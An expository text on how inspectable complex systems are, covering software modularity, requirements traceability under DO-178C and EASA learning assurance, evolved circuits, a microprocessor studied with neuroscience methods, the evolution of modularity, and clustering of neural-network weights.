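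MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin made both kinds of comparison in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006). They used design structure matrices to compare Linux, an operating system that volunteers and companies developed in the open, with Mozilla, a web browser that began as one company's proprietary product. Linux was significantly more modular than the first version of Mozilla. Mozilla's developers then redesigned it to make it more modular, and the new version was significantly more modular than both the first version and Linux.

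The difference between Linux and the first Mozilla is hard to interpret because an operating system and a browser do different jobs and may need different structures. Mozilla's redesign is better evidence that people can produce modularity on purpose, because the comparison is between two versions of the same browser. It doesn't show how much easier the new version was to inspect. Showing that would require measuring how well people could predict the browser's behaviour from its parts.

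### How designed modules fail

Local checking is reliable only to the extent that modules affect each other solely through their interfaces. In the wind-turbine gearbox, the same oil shortage affected separate parts without passing through their interfaces. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) describes several similar effects in software that uses machine learning. One arises from undeclared consumers. If one team's model writes its predictions to a log and another team feeds that log into its own system, a later change to the model may break the second system, which the model's owners don't know exists.

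Two systems can also influence each other through the people who use them. Suppose one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving either program changes what visitors click on, which changes the data the other learns from. An inspector could read all the code in both programs and not find this connection. Compilers and similar tools can list dependencies in code, but Sculley and colleagues noted that tools for tracing dependencies in data were far less common.

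Even improving a module can cause damage by these routes. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a heating system has learned from experience to switch on when the reading falls below 21, which keeps the house at a true 19. If someone corrects the thermometer, the heating will keep the house at 21. The thermometer now meets its specification better, but the heating depended on an error that was never part of the contract.

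Other failures come from concerns that cut across modules. A designer can hide a decision in one module only if its effects stay there, and no way of dividing a program achieves that for every decision. Both of Parnas's designs assume that the lines stay the same once indexing begins. To let users edit titles while the index is on display, programmers would have to make the Circular Shifter update its list, the Alphabetizer sort it again and Output replace what it had already shown. Security, speed and error handling often cut across modules in the same way. To check whether a program ever reveals a password, an inspector may have to look at every module that handles one.

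Boundaries can also erode as people change a program. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) measured 23 releases of Firefox, the browser that grew out of the Mozilla project. Firefox's propagation cost rose from 4.02% in version 1.0 to 24.24% in version 5.0, then stayed fairly steady. This sixfold rise is much too large to be explained by a drop in the number of files, which could also push the figure up. Version 1.0 had 12,822 files, and no later release had fewer than 9,478.

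Direct dependencies were sparse throughout. In an average release, a change to a randomly chosen file could affect about ten others directly, and about 2,300 if indirect dependencies were included. After version 3.5, the density of direct dependencies fell while the propagation cost stayed high, so a programmer who looked only at each file's immediate neighbours could easily have concluded that the program was becoming more modular.

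Old, unused code is another form of erosion. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code in its system behaved unexpectedly. Someone who inspected only the parts believed to be in use would have missed that code.

### Changing anything changes everything

Conventional programs at least start with boundaries, though these can erode. Sculley and colleagues argued that strict boundaries are hard to enforce in a machine-learning system, because people use machine learning in exactly those cases where they can't write down the desired behaviour without relying on data. This is a problem for contracts, since an inspector can't check a guarantee that nobody can state.

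Sculley and colleagues summed up the result as the principle that changing anything changes everything. If engineers alter, add or remove one input to a model, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. Suppose a model predicts delivery times from the distance and the number of traffic lights, and has learned to allow three minutes per kilometre and one minute per light. If there are on average two lights per kilometre and engineers remove the count of lights, retraining will raise the allowance for distance to about five minutes per kilometre. They extended the principle to training settings and the selection of data.

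One remedy they considered is to train several models separately and combine their answers, which works well when a problem divides naturally into parts. But combined models can still depend on each other. Suppose three models vote on ten questions, and each gets two wrong, but no two models miss the same question. The majority is then right every time. If engineers improve one model so that it misses only one question, but another model also misses that question, the majority now gets it wrong. The improved model passes a stricter local check, but the whole system is worse. The local checks measured only average accuracy, and predicting the vote also requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong.

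Sculley and colleagues based their principle on experience with working systems and did not measure how often it holds. Taken literally, it is too strong. If the number of traffic lights were unrelated to distance, removing that input would have left the allowance per kilometre roughly unchanged. The principle is also mainly about what happens when people change and retrain a system. Two parts of a network may shape each other throughout training and still work independently once the weights are fixed.

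## Requirements traceability: recording what each part is for

A contract defines what a module must do for other modules, but not why anyone wanted it. Suppose a function reports "low" whenever an aircraft is below 500 feet. An inspector can check that it does so, but to judge whether 500 is the right number, the inspector needs a record that connects the number to a purpose. Requirements traceability supplies such records. In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein defined it as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", both forwards and backwards. Forwards means from the requirement's origin, through specification and development, to the finished product in use.

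### One requirement, down and up

Aviation has some of the strictest rules about these links. Companies that write airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published as ED-12C. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), US and European regulators accept it as the definitive way to show that airborne software meets their rules.

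DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. The table traces an invented example, a warning against landing with the wheels up.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft shall warn the crew if they are about to land with the landing gear up. |
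| High-level requirement H7 | The software shall turn the warning on within 1 second when height is below 500 feet, speed is below 150 knots and any gear leg is not locked down. |
| Low-level requirement L21 | Ten times a second, the function shall add 1 to a counter if all the conditions in H7 hold, and otherwise set the counter to 0. |
| Low-level requirement L22 | The warning shall be on whenever the counter is 5 or more. |
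| Test of H7 | Set height to 400 feet and speed to 140 knots, unlock one leg, and confirm that the warning comes on within 1 second. |

The code is short:

```
if height < 500 and speed < 150 and not all_locked:
    counter = counter + 1
else:
    counter = 0
warning = (counter >= 5)
```

On the forward pass, a reviewer confirms that something at the level below fulfils each requirement, and that a test checks the result. For example, L21 and L22 together meet H7's one-second limit for turning on the warning. With ten checks a second, the first comes at most 0.1 seconds after the conditions begin to hold and the fifth comes 0.4 seconds later, so the warning comes on within half a second. If nobody had written a low-level requirement about the gear legs, the reviewer would find that part of H7 was not covered.

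The backward pass starts from the code. A reviewer who wonders why the code contains the number 5 can follow the link to L22, but nothing in H7 explains the wait for five checks. The programmers added the delay so that one faulty reading wouldn't set off the warning. DO-178C calls the delay a derived requirement, because it adds behaviour that the requirements above it don't specify, and the programmers must report it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. The assessors may know that in heavy rain the height sensor drops out for a moment three times a second. The counter would then never reach 5, so the warning wouldn't sound.

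Now suppose the reviewer also finds this line at the end:

```
if maintenance_switch: warning = False
```

No requirement mentions a maintenance switch. Perhaps mechanics needed silence while working on the gear and nobody wrote that down. In that case, the team should add a requirement and consider what happens if the switch sticks in flight. Or perhaps a programmer added the line for a laboratory trial and forgot to delete it. The reviewer can't tell which is true from the code alone, but the missing link is a reason to find out. A backward pass should catch obsolete code like Knight Capital's.

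### Checking the links by measurement

People who draw the links can make mistakes. A programmer might link the whole function to L21 and L22, including the line about the switch. DO-178C therefore adds structural coverage analysis. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code the tests exercised. Since no requirement mentions the switch, no test turns it on, and the instruction that silences the warning never runs. The engineers must then explain why it didn't run. They may have missed a test or a requirement, the code may serve no purpose, or someone may have disabled it deliberately because it belongs to an option that this aircraft lacks.

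The required coverage depends on the harm a failure could cause. DO-178C has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level C requires the tests to run every statement. Level B also requires them to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A also requires them to show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage.

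The strictest criterion can find code that the others miss. Suppose the programmer had put the switch into the first line, so that the counter went up only if the aircraft was low and slow, a leg was unlocked and the switch was off. Two tests, one in which the warning should sound and one with the aircraft too high, would run every statement and make the decision come out both ways. The switch could stay off in both, so the code would pass at levels B and C. To meet the level A criterion for the three conditions in H7, engineers need four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which a different one fails each time. None of these tests shows that the switch can change the outcome, so the analysis would report the switch as uncovered.

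At level D, DO-178C requires engineers to link the high-level requirements to the system requirements and to tests, but it does not require structural coverage or links between code and low-level requirements.

No coverage criterion can reveal a requirement that everyone forgot. A seaplane lands on water with its wheels up, so if the team fitted this function to one, the warning would sound at every proper water landing, even if every link were correct and every test passed. Gotel and Finkelstein drew on studies involving more than 100 practitioners and concluded that most of the problems people blamed on poor traceability arose before the specification existed, because nobody had recorded where the requirements came from. An inspector who doubts the figure of 150 knots needs to know who chose it and for which aircraft.

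### Whether the links help people

Engineers must update trace links whenever they change the software, which takes time. Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, found no published evaluation of whether the links were useful, so they ran a controlled experiment. Their 71 subjects repeated real maintenance tasks from two third-party software projects, using trace links for only half of the tasks. The subjects sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on how well they solved the problem rather than how well they could program.

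With trace links, the subjects were on average 24% faster and produced 50% more correct solutions, so they did not gain speed by being careless. The 50% is a relative increase, which could mean a rise from 40 correct solutions in 100 to 60, or from 20 to 30.

The experiment is good evidence that links help people understand a program well enough to plan a change, but weaker evidence that they help with safety inspection. A maintenance task starts from a known request, and the links help someone find the code it concerns. An inspector on a backward pass is looking for behaviour that nobody requested, such as the maintenance switch, so faster maintenance doesn't show that links would improve inspection. A sketch on paper also can't be run, so it can't reveal a side effect that its author overlooked. Links can also mislead, and an inspector who trusted the false link from the switch to L22 might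 be worse off than one with no links.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose engineers want a system that finds the runway in a camera image and marks it for the pilot. They can write a high-level requirement that the system shall mark the runway correctly in at least 99% of images taken in daylight with visibility above 5 kilometres. But they can't write low-level requirements that define a runway in terms of pixels, which is why they would train a neural network. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes more generally that behaviour learned from data may be hard to describe fully by breaking requirements down step by step.

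Training then produces millions of weights that can't be traced directly to requirements. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs". Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise write that people can't interpret the weights of deep networks, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation.

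Conventional programs, like neural networks, can contain tables of numbers. If a program looks up the right landing speed for an aircraft's mass, an inspector can compare each entry with the flight manual, because each entry has its own meaning. A weight in the runway network has no such meaning, because training set it together with all the others, only to reduce the loss, so nobody can usefully say which requirement it serves. Researchers have tried to split weights into pieces with separate roles, but engineers can't ordinarily link a trained network's weights to requirements.

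The code that runs the network is much easier to trace. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, and replaces negative sums with zero, and an engineer can link each line to a requirement. But the same code would run a network that finds runways, one that finds cats, or one with random weights.

Structural coverage fails for the same reason. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. One image produces positive sums in some of the network's thousands of units and negative sums in others, so it runs every line of code and produces both outcomes of the only decision, whether a sum is below zero. Because that decision has only one condition, the image would satisfy even the level A criterion. Incomplete coverage led engineers to a switch in the landing gear software that no requirement explained.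 Coverage of the runway network is complete after one image, so it can't lead engineers to anything the network may have learned beyond its requirements.

For example, every runway in the training images might have had a hangar beside it, and the network might have learned to look for the hangar. This behaviour would be unrequested, like the maintenance switch, but no line of code would contain it, and it might not correspond to any particular weight. Test images from the same airports would not expose it either. The engineers would have to think of testing the network on a runway without a hangar.

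### Tracing the data and the training

Aviation regulators have responded by asking for records of what went into the network. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, EASA accepts that requirements-based assurance methods need significant changes when a design relies on learning. It proposes learning assurance, which means planned and systematic work to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The resulting system must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, handle inputs it has not seen before, and be robust.

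The links start with the system's operating conditions. EASA wants applicants to define these for the whole system, then define a matching set for the machine-learning part and trace each condition in it to its counterpart in the first set, if it has one. The second set may have narrower ranges, such as better weather, and extra entries, such as image brightness or camera blur from vibration.

Applicants derive data requirements from these conditions. The requirements include accuracy, format, label quality and whether the data represent the conditions of use. Applicants must also be able to trace the data to their source and through every later operation. EASA bases the process on separate data sets for training, validation during development, and testing.

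These links allow a version of the forward and backward passes. Suppose the runway system must work in four kinds of light, in three ranges of visibility and on three kinds of surface, which makes 36 combinations. If the engineers require 500 images of each, they need 18,000. An inspector going forwards might find that only 12 images show a wet runway at dusk, which would be a defect even if the network had not yet failed. Going backwards, the inspector might find thousands of images of grass airstrips that no requirement calls for, and ask why they are there. But the combinations include only conditions that someone thought to list, so all 18,000 images could include a hangar and still meet the requirement.

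The records are also useful after a failure. If the system misses a runway, investigators can identify the version of the network, the training run that produced it and the data used. They may notice that few training images resemble the one in which it missed the runway, which suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. To test the idea, engineers could add similar images and retrain, though retraining may alter other behaviour.

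EASA has also kept the rule about derived requirements. If engineers discover that the network needs images with a certain minimum contrast, they must report this new requirement to the people who assess the system's safety. The assessors can then ask whether the camera will provide enough contrast at dusk. The rule works for decisions that engineers know they have made, so it can't cover the network's reliance on hangars, which nobody chose or knows to report.

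Even the links that EASA does want are not routine yet. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods applicants should use, and describes tracing from a system's operating conditions down to the neural network as a key remaining challenge. EASA (2024) reported on a two-year research project it managed, which looked for ways to demonstrate that data are representative and that a model generalises and is robust. All three concern how the network performs on its inputs, and none would show what an individual weight is for.

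In its concept paper, EASA doesn't treat records of data as a full substitute for understanding the network. It asks for explanations that would help developers and investigators find errors in the model, and it aims to open the "AI black box" as far as practicable. It accepts that this may not always be possible, in which case applicants may need to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. EASA will initially limit networks trained on labelled examples to levels below A and B, and systems that learn from unlabelled data to level D.

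### A standard still in draft

The concept paper is guidance issued ahead of formal rules. EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International have had a joint committee since 2019 to write a standard that could do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. In August 2025, the committee still had to address about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's web page for the committee, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

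EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published a first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it had not responded to the comments as of September, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

The August 2025 draft of ED-324 covers only networks trained on labelled examples that stop learning before they enter service. It treats one or more models, together with the processing of their data, as a machine-learning constituent, "a single entity for assurance purposes". Engineers write requirements for this entity, trace them to the system above, and verify the data and the trained model against them. They must also check that the model still performs as it did in training when it runs on the aircraft's hardware, since they may have had to change it, for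 example by rounding its weights to save memory. Under the three conditions for inspection, the constituent is an identifiable part with a recorded purpose, but the draft does not require anything inside the model to be identifiable or to have a recorded purpose.

The draft stops at level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. Level C is a considerable step, because it is the lowest level at which DO-178C requires links down to the code and coverage of every statement. At level D, a neural network doesn't need those links because conventional software doesn't need them either.

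The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, began at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the FAA and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on a way to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins documented the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The project shows that a regulator can accept this kind of evidence for a minor function. The case was unusually easy because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to calculate what it ought to suggest for any input. They can't do that for runways in photographs.

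The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how engineers develop a model instead of evaluating the model installed on the aircraft. This is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad network. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes with a slight change in input, and then show that the model meets them. These measurements would test the deployed network more directly than records of its training. But both could be low on images from the training airports even if the network were relying on the hangar.

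## Systems nobody designed, and a microprocessor studied without its plans

Well-kept conventional software has both modules and records of what they are for, so it is hard to tell how much each helps an inspector. Two electronic systems help separate the two effects. One is a circuit produced by an automatic search, with neither modules nor a designer. The other is a commercial microprocessor with a modular design, which two researchers studied as if its plans had been lost.

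### A circuit with no designer

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to make a chip distinguish two tones. The chip was a grid of identical cells, and the bits in its memory determined what each cell computed and which neighbours it took input from. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the experiment, which used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid that took 1,800 bits to configure. The tones were signals that switched on and off 1,000 or 10,000 times a second. The output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

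A clock to time the signal would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than that.

The search started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by the difference in its average output voltage between the two tones. It then copied the best string unchanged and made 49 more, mostly from high scorers, by mixing pairs of strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. None of the original 50 circuits showed any ability at the task. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit performed it without visible error. The score depended only on the output, so the procedure did not reward circuits for having separate parts.

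Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed to perform well. He ruled out about half of the circuit by tracing every path that led to the output. He also had the computer hold cells at constant values, one after another, and leave each one fixed if performance didn't suffer. This form of ablation left 32 cells that affected performance, some of which had no connected path to the output. Fixing the value of one such cell made the circuit perform much worse, although no neighbouring cell used that value. Thompson suggested that the cells might influence each other through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which. An inspector with the complete wiring diagram would have wrongly concluded that the unconnected cells were irrelevant.

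Fixing a single cell near one corner had too small an effect for the automatic test to detect. Fixing all the cells there had a noticeable effect because their weak influences added up, as they do in a building with many ducts.

The circuit also depended on its physical surroundings. It worked across the roughly 10°C range that the chip experienced during the search, but at 23.5°C or 43°C the output became unsteady for one of the tones. Thompson expected the same configuration to fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips have identical electrical properties. In this experiment he tested only a different region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score there, although another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of perfect. Another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance.

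Thompson contrasted this with the work of human designers, who break a circuit into parts that they can understand individually, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at higher levels. He thought the search could use less silicon than a human designer would need because it worked without these restrictions, though he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

Better records would not have helped much, because the search had never given the cells separate purposes to record. Thompson knew the goal, the scoring formula and the final configuration, much as engineers know a neural network's loss, training data and weights. Davidson, in *Creatures from primordial silicone*, describes a similar circuit of Thompson's that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop". Thompson didn't know how it worked, and he had no designer to ask.

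### A modular chip without its plans

A microprocessor, by contrast, has parts with definite purposes. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on the processor from an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, accurately enough to run games in simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore see the state of every transistor at every moment and disable any of them, which is far more than neuroscientists can do with a brain.

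They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

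Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that are not specific to any game. Yet the 186 transistors that each stopped only one game when disabled look specialised, and two of them form a double dissociation if disabling one stops only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stops only Space Invaders.

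Suppose one transistor carries a 1 from the lowest binary digit to the next when the processor adds two numbers. This carry is needed only when both numbers are odd, because only then do both end in 1 in binary. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds two odd numbers before its first frame, then breaking this transistor stops only Donkey Kong from starting. Space Invaders might need the same carry a second later. The experiment would correctly show which games need the transistor to start, but it would be wrong to conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

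Other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. Most pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated 64 transistors as independent predicted very poorly how often they switched together. An analyst who checked only pairs could therefore mistake interdependent parts for nearly separate ones.

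Jonas and Kording knew what a good answer would look like, because engineers have named each of the chip's modules and know how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, one module decodes instructions and another does arithmetic. The methods found real patterns but didn't recover this description, so a system can be modular without its modules being obvious to someone who has all the data.

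Two things besides the missing design records made the task harder, so the study doesn't measure the value of those records alone. A single transistor is too small to have a meaningful purpose, and starting a game is too broad a task to isolate one function. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running. They also said they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. An engineer who has seen other processors would expect an adder even without this chip's plans, but researchers have much less experience of which parts to expect in trained neural networks.

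If a modular system's records are missing, an inspector may be able to reconstruct them by describing its parts. A system like Thompson's circuit may have no separate parts to describe. Modular structure is therefore a more basic requirement for inspection than records, and whether training produces it matters a great deal for neural networks. Like Thompson's search, training scores only the output.

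### Goals that change piece by piece

Simulated evolution towards a constant goal usually produces networks that are not modular, although Simon's watchmaker parable suggests that modular systems should be easier to evolve. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, even a network that starts out modular quickly gains connections that improve its score and make it less modular.

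In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits and small neural networks, and found that they could produce modules by repeatedly changing the goal. According to *Evolution of Modularity*, a forum post based on a textbook by Alon, they switched the goal every 20 generations but changed only one or two pieces of it each time. For example, a network that looks at eight pixels might first have to report whether there are objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there is one on either side. Both goals require the network to recognise left and right objects, and only the way it combines the answers changes.

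*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review, reports that modules did not evolve under constant goals or under goals that changed at random. For modules to evolve, the new goals had to reuse the old sub-goals. Evolution was also faster under these modularly varying goals than under a constant one, and modularity declined if the goals stopped varying.

A rough calculation shows why modules might help. Suppose a network with separate left and right detectors can adapt to the new goal through one mutation, which each offspring has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying. In a population of 1,000, about ten offspring will have it in the next generation. Suppose a tangled network needs three such mutations at once, and none helps without the others. The chance is then one in a million per offspring, so the population would need about 1,000 generations to produce one with all three,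 but the goal changes every 20. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also suggests a mechanism for the faster evolution.

The type of mutation matters too. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that modular goals led to modular structure when mutations multiplied a connection's strength by a random number, but not when they added a random number to it. Multiplication keeps a connection near zero close to zero, so missing connections tend to stay missing, whereas addition can bring them back. Gradient descent also adds a number to every weight, but that number is calculated to reduce the loss rather than chosen at random.

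Some evidence comes from nature. Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, though the correlation could have other causes. The forum post contrasts these with the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. Its job hardly ever changes, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own.

### Connections that cost something

Modules can also appear when the goal stays the same. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2012) gave networks the eight-pixel task with the fixed goal of reporting whether there is an object on both sides. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of the 256 possible patterns that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured networks with a lower connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of their connections, but took this cost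 into account only a quarter of the time. Clune and colleagues ran 50 trials of each condition, with 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

| Best network in each trial | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score, *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different modules | 0% of trials | 56% of trials |
| One unit answers the left question perfectly and another the right | 0% of trials | 39% of trials |
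| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |

*Q* compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance, using the division into modules that gives the highest score. If a network had two equal groups with every possible connection inside each, a *Q* of 0.42 would mean that about 9% of the possible connections between the groups exist, and 0.18 would mean about 47%. The evolved networks were less regular than this, so the percentages are only a guide.

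Clune and colleagues describe the 56% figure as a measure of functional modularity, but it is based on how the connections divide up the inputs. The 39% figure is better evidence about function because it depends on what individual units compute. Neither figure comes from disabling a module to see which ability disappears.

Clune and colleagues ran controls that rule out several simpler explanations. Selecting for a random number in place of low cost gave significantly lower modularity, so adding just any second objective was not enough. Nor was giving the networks more chances to lose connections, since making removals ten times as likely as additions produced no modules without selection for low cost. *Q* was still 0.35 when the positions of the inputs were shuffled, so the modularity did not arise only because short connections favoured grouping neighbouring inputs into left and right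 halves. A cost based on the number of connections, regardless of length, also produced modular networks.

Their search for good networks of every kind helps to explain the result. Networks could perform perfectly at almost any level of modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favour modular networks. Among perfect networks below a certain cost, those with the lowest cost were the most modular.

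When Clune and colleagues changed the goal from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side, the networks that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for the others. They also varied the goals regularly, as Kashtan and Alon had done. At its most effective, this produced about as much modularity as a connection cost with a fixed goal, and combining the two produced more. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that networks evolved a hierarchy of modules only with a connection cost, even when the task was hierarchical.

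In one control experiment, Clune and colleagues gave networks a task that doesn't divide into left and right. The networks had to report whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost made these networks more modular too, though less so than on the divisible task. A network can therefore have densely connected groups of units that match no natural division of its task, so people inspecting it can't assume that each group handles a separate part of the task. Clune and colleagues say that functional modules make evolved networks easier to understand, but they didn't test this on people.

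### What ordinary training has in their place

Ordinary gradient training usually has neither an explicit connection cost nor goals that vary in this systematic way. Engineers choose the connections in advance, and a standard layer needs the same computation for a weight of 0.001 as for a weight of 3. The loss function normally stays the same throughout training. The evolutionary evidence suggests that such networks should not be very modular. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) states that gradient descent in large networks tends not to find modular solutions, even for modular tasks.

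But common training methods may have similar effects. One is regularisation, which means any addition to training that discourages a network from fitting its examples too closely. *regularization causes modularity causes generalization*, a forum post labelled exploratory, argues that regularisation makes networks more modular. Its author also suspects that the language model GPT-3 is fairly modular even without the techniques the post lists.

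The most obvious substitute for a connection cost is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights and so shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the shrinkage is 0.1% per step, a weight that does nothing to reduce the loss halves in about 700 steps, so useless connections between unrelated parts of a network should fade. But weight decay also favours spreading a useful signal over many weak connections. If a unit can get the same signal through one connection of strength 1 or two of strength 0.5, the sum of squares is 1 for the single connection and only 0.5 for the pair. Penalising the number of connections would favour the single one. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights, as some engineers do, penalises both options equally.

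Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, can also both encourage and discourage modularity. If a unit detects objects on the left, input from a unit on the right is irrelevant to it. Dropout makes that input vary at random, so training should weaken the connection. But dropout also favours duplication. If a unit gets a signal from two copies that drop out independently, each at half strength, the variance of the signal is half what it would be with one copy. The copies could all be inside one module or scattered across the network. In either case, removing one of them might change very little.

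*Modular connectivity in neural networks* reports that a penalty modelling a different kind of noise made networks more modular, but only with enough data. The penalty multiplies each unit's activity by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. It is based on Poisson noise, which resembles the irregular firing of real neurons and has a variance equal to the average activity *a*. A connection of weight *w* passes on a variance of *w*²*a*, and adding this up over a unit's outgoing connections gives the penalty. Standard training does not include it, so the result shows that gradient descent can find modules with a suitable penalty, not that it usually does.

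Varied training data might take the place of varying goals. A language model is trained on grammar, arithmetic and programming in many combinations, which resembles Kashtan and Alon's reuse of sub-goals. The main difference is that training normally mixes the tasks together. If every batch of examples includes both versions of the eight-pixel task, with a signal indicating which one applies, the network has a single, larger goal that never changes. Separate detectors also have less of an advantage under gradient descent, which can adjust any number of weights in the same step without needing a lucky combination of mutations.

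A network may also become modular without changing goals if it must do several things at once. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* supports this with simulated gene networks that each had to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions. Modules let a network gain a new pattern without disrupting an old one. This setup is closer to training on mixed data than a setup with changing goals is, but later results are less encouraging. In a related model with alternating targets, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity for any combination of settings. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) re-examined the original kind of simulation and found that less modular networks generally recovered their targets more reliably.

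The effect may also depend on starting with few connections. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that selecting for a second pattern increased modularity more in sparser networks. Most neural networks start training with every connection in a layer present, and mild penalties may not remove enough of them. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* suggests that connections between two groups of units may have to be extremely scarce before the groups take on separate functions. If so, weight decay could make a network's weights look more modular long before its parts do different jobs.

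## Looking for clusters in a network's weights

Training might produce separable groups of units in a network even though the loss doesn't reward them, and anyone with the weights can look for these groups. Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for them using a method from graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by links. An earlier version of their work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), applies the same method to small fully connected networks, in which each unit can take input from every unit in the previous layer.

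### From weights to a score

The method has four steps:

1. Treat each unit as a point, including the input pixels and the outputs. Join two units if there is a weight between them, and make the strength of the link the weight's absolute value, so that −0.5 counts the same as 0.5.
2. Divide the points into *k* groups with a procedure called spectral clustering. The 2021 version uses 12 groups and the 2020 version usually uses 4.
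3. Score the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut.
4. Shuffle the weights at random within each layer, repeat the first three steps on the shuffled network, and see whether the real network scores lower than many such shuffles.

The n-cut adds up, over all the groups, the share of each group's connection weight that leads outside it:

n-cut(*X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, outside) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, outside) is the total strength of the links leaving group *i*. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), adds up the strengths of all the links at each of the group's units, so it counts a link inside the group twice, once at each end. Some textbooks halve the whole sum.

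In the building with four rooms, rooms 1 and 2 are joined by a link of strength 1 and have two outside links of 0.01 each. The pair's volume is 2 + 0.02 = 2.02, and the share leading outside is 0.02/2.02, or about 0.01. The other pair is the same, so the n-cut is about 0.02. If all the walls have a coupling of 1, each pair has a volume of 4, of which 2 leads outside, and the n-cut is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

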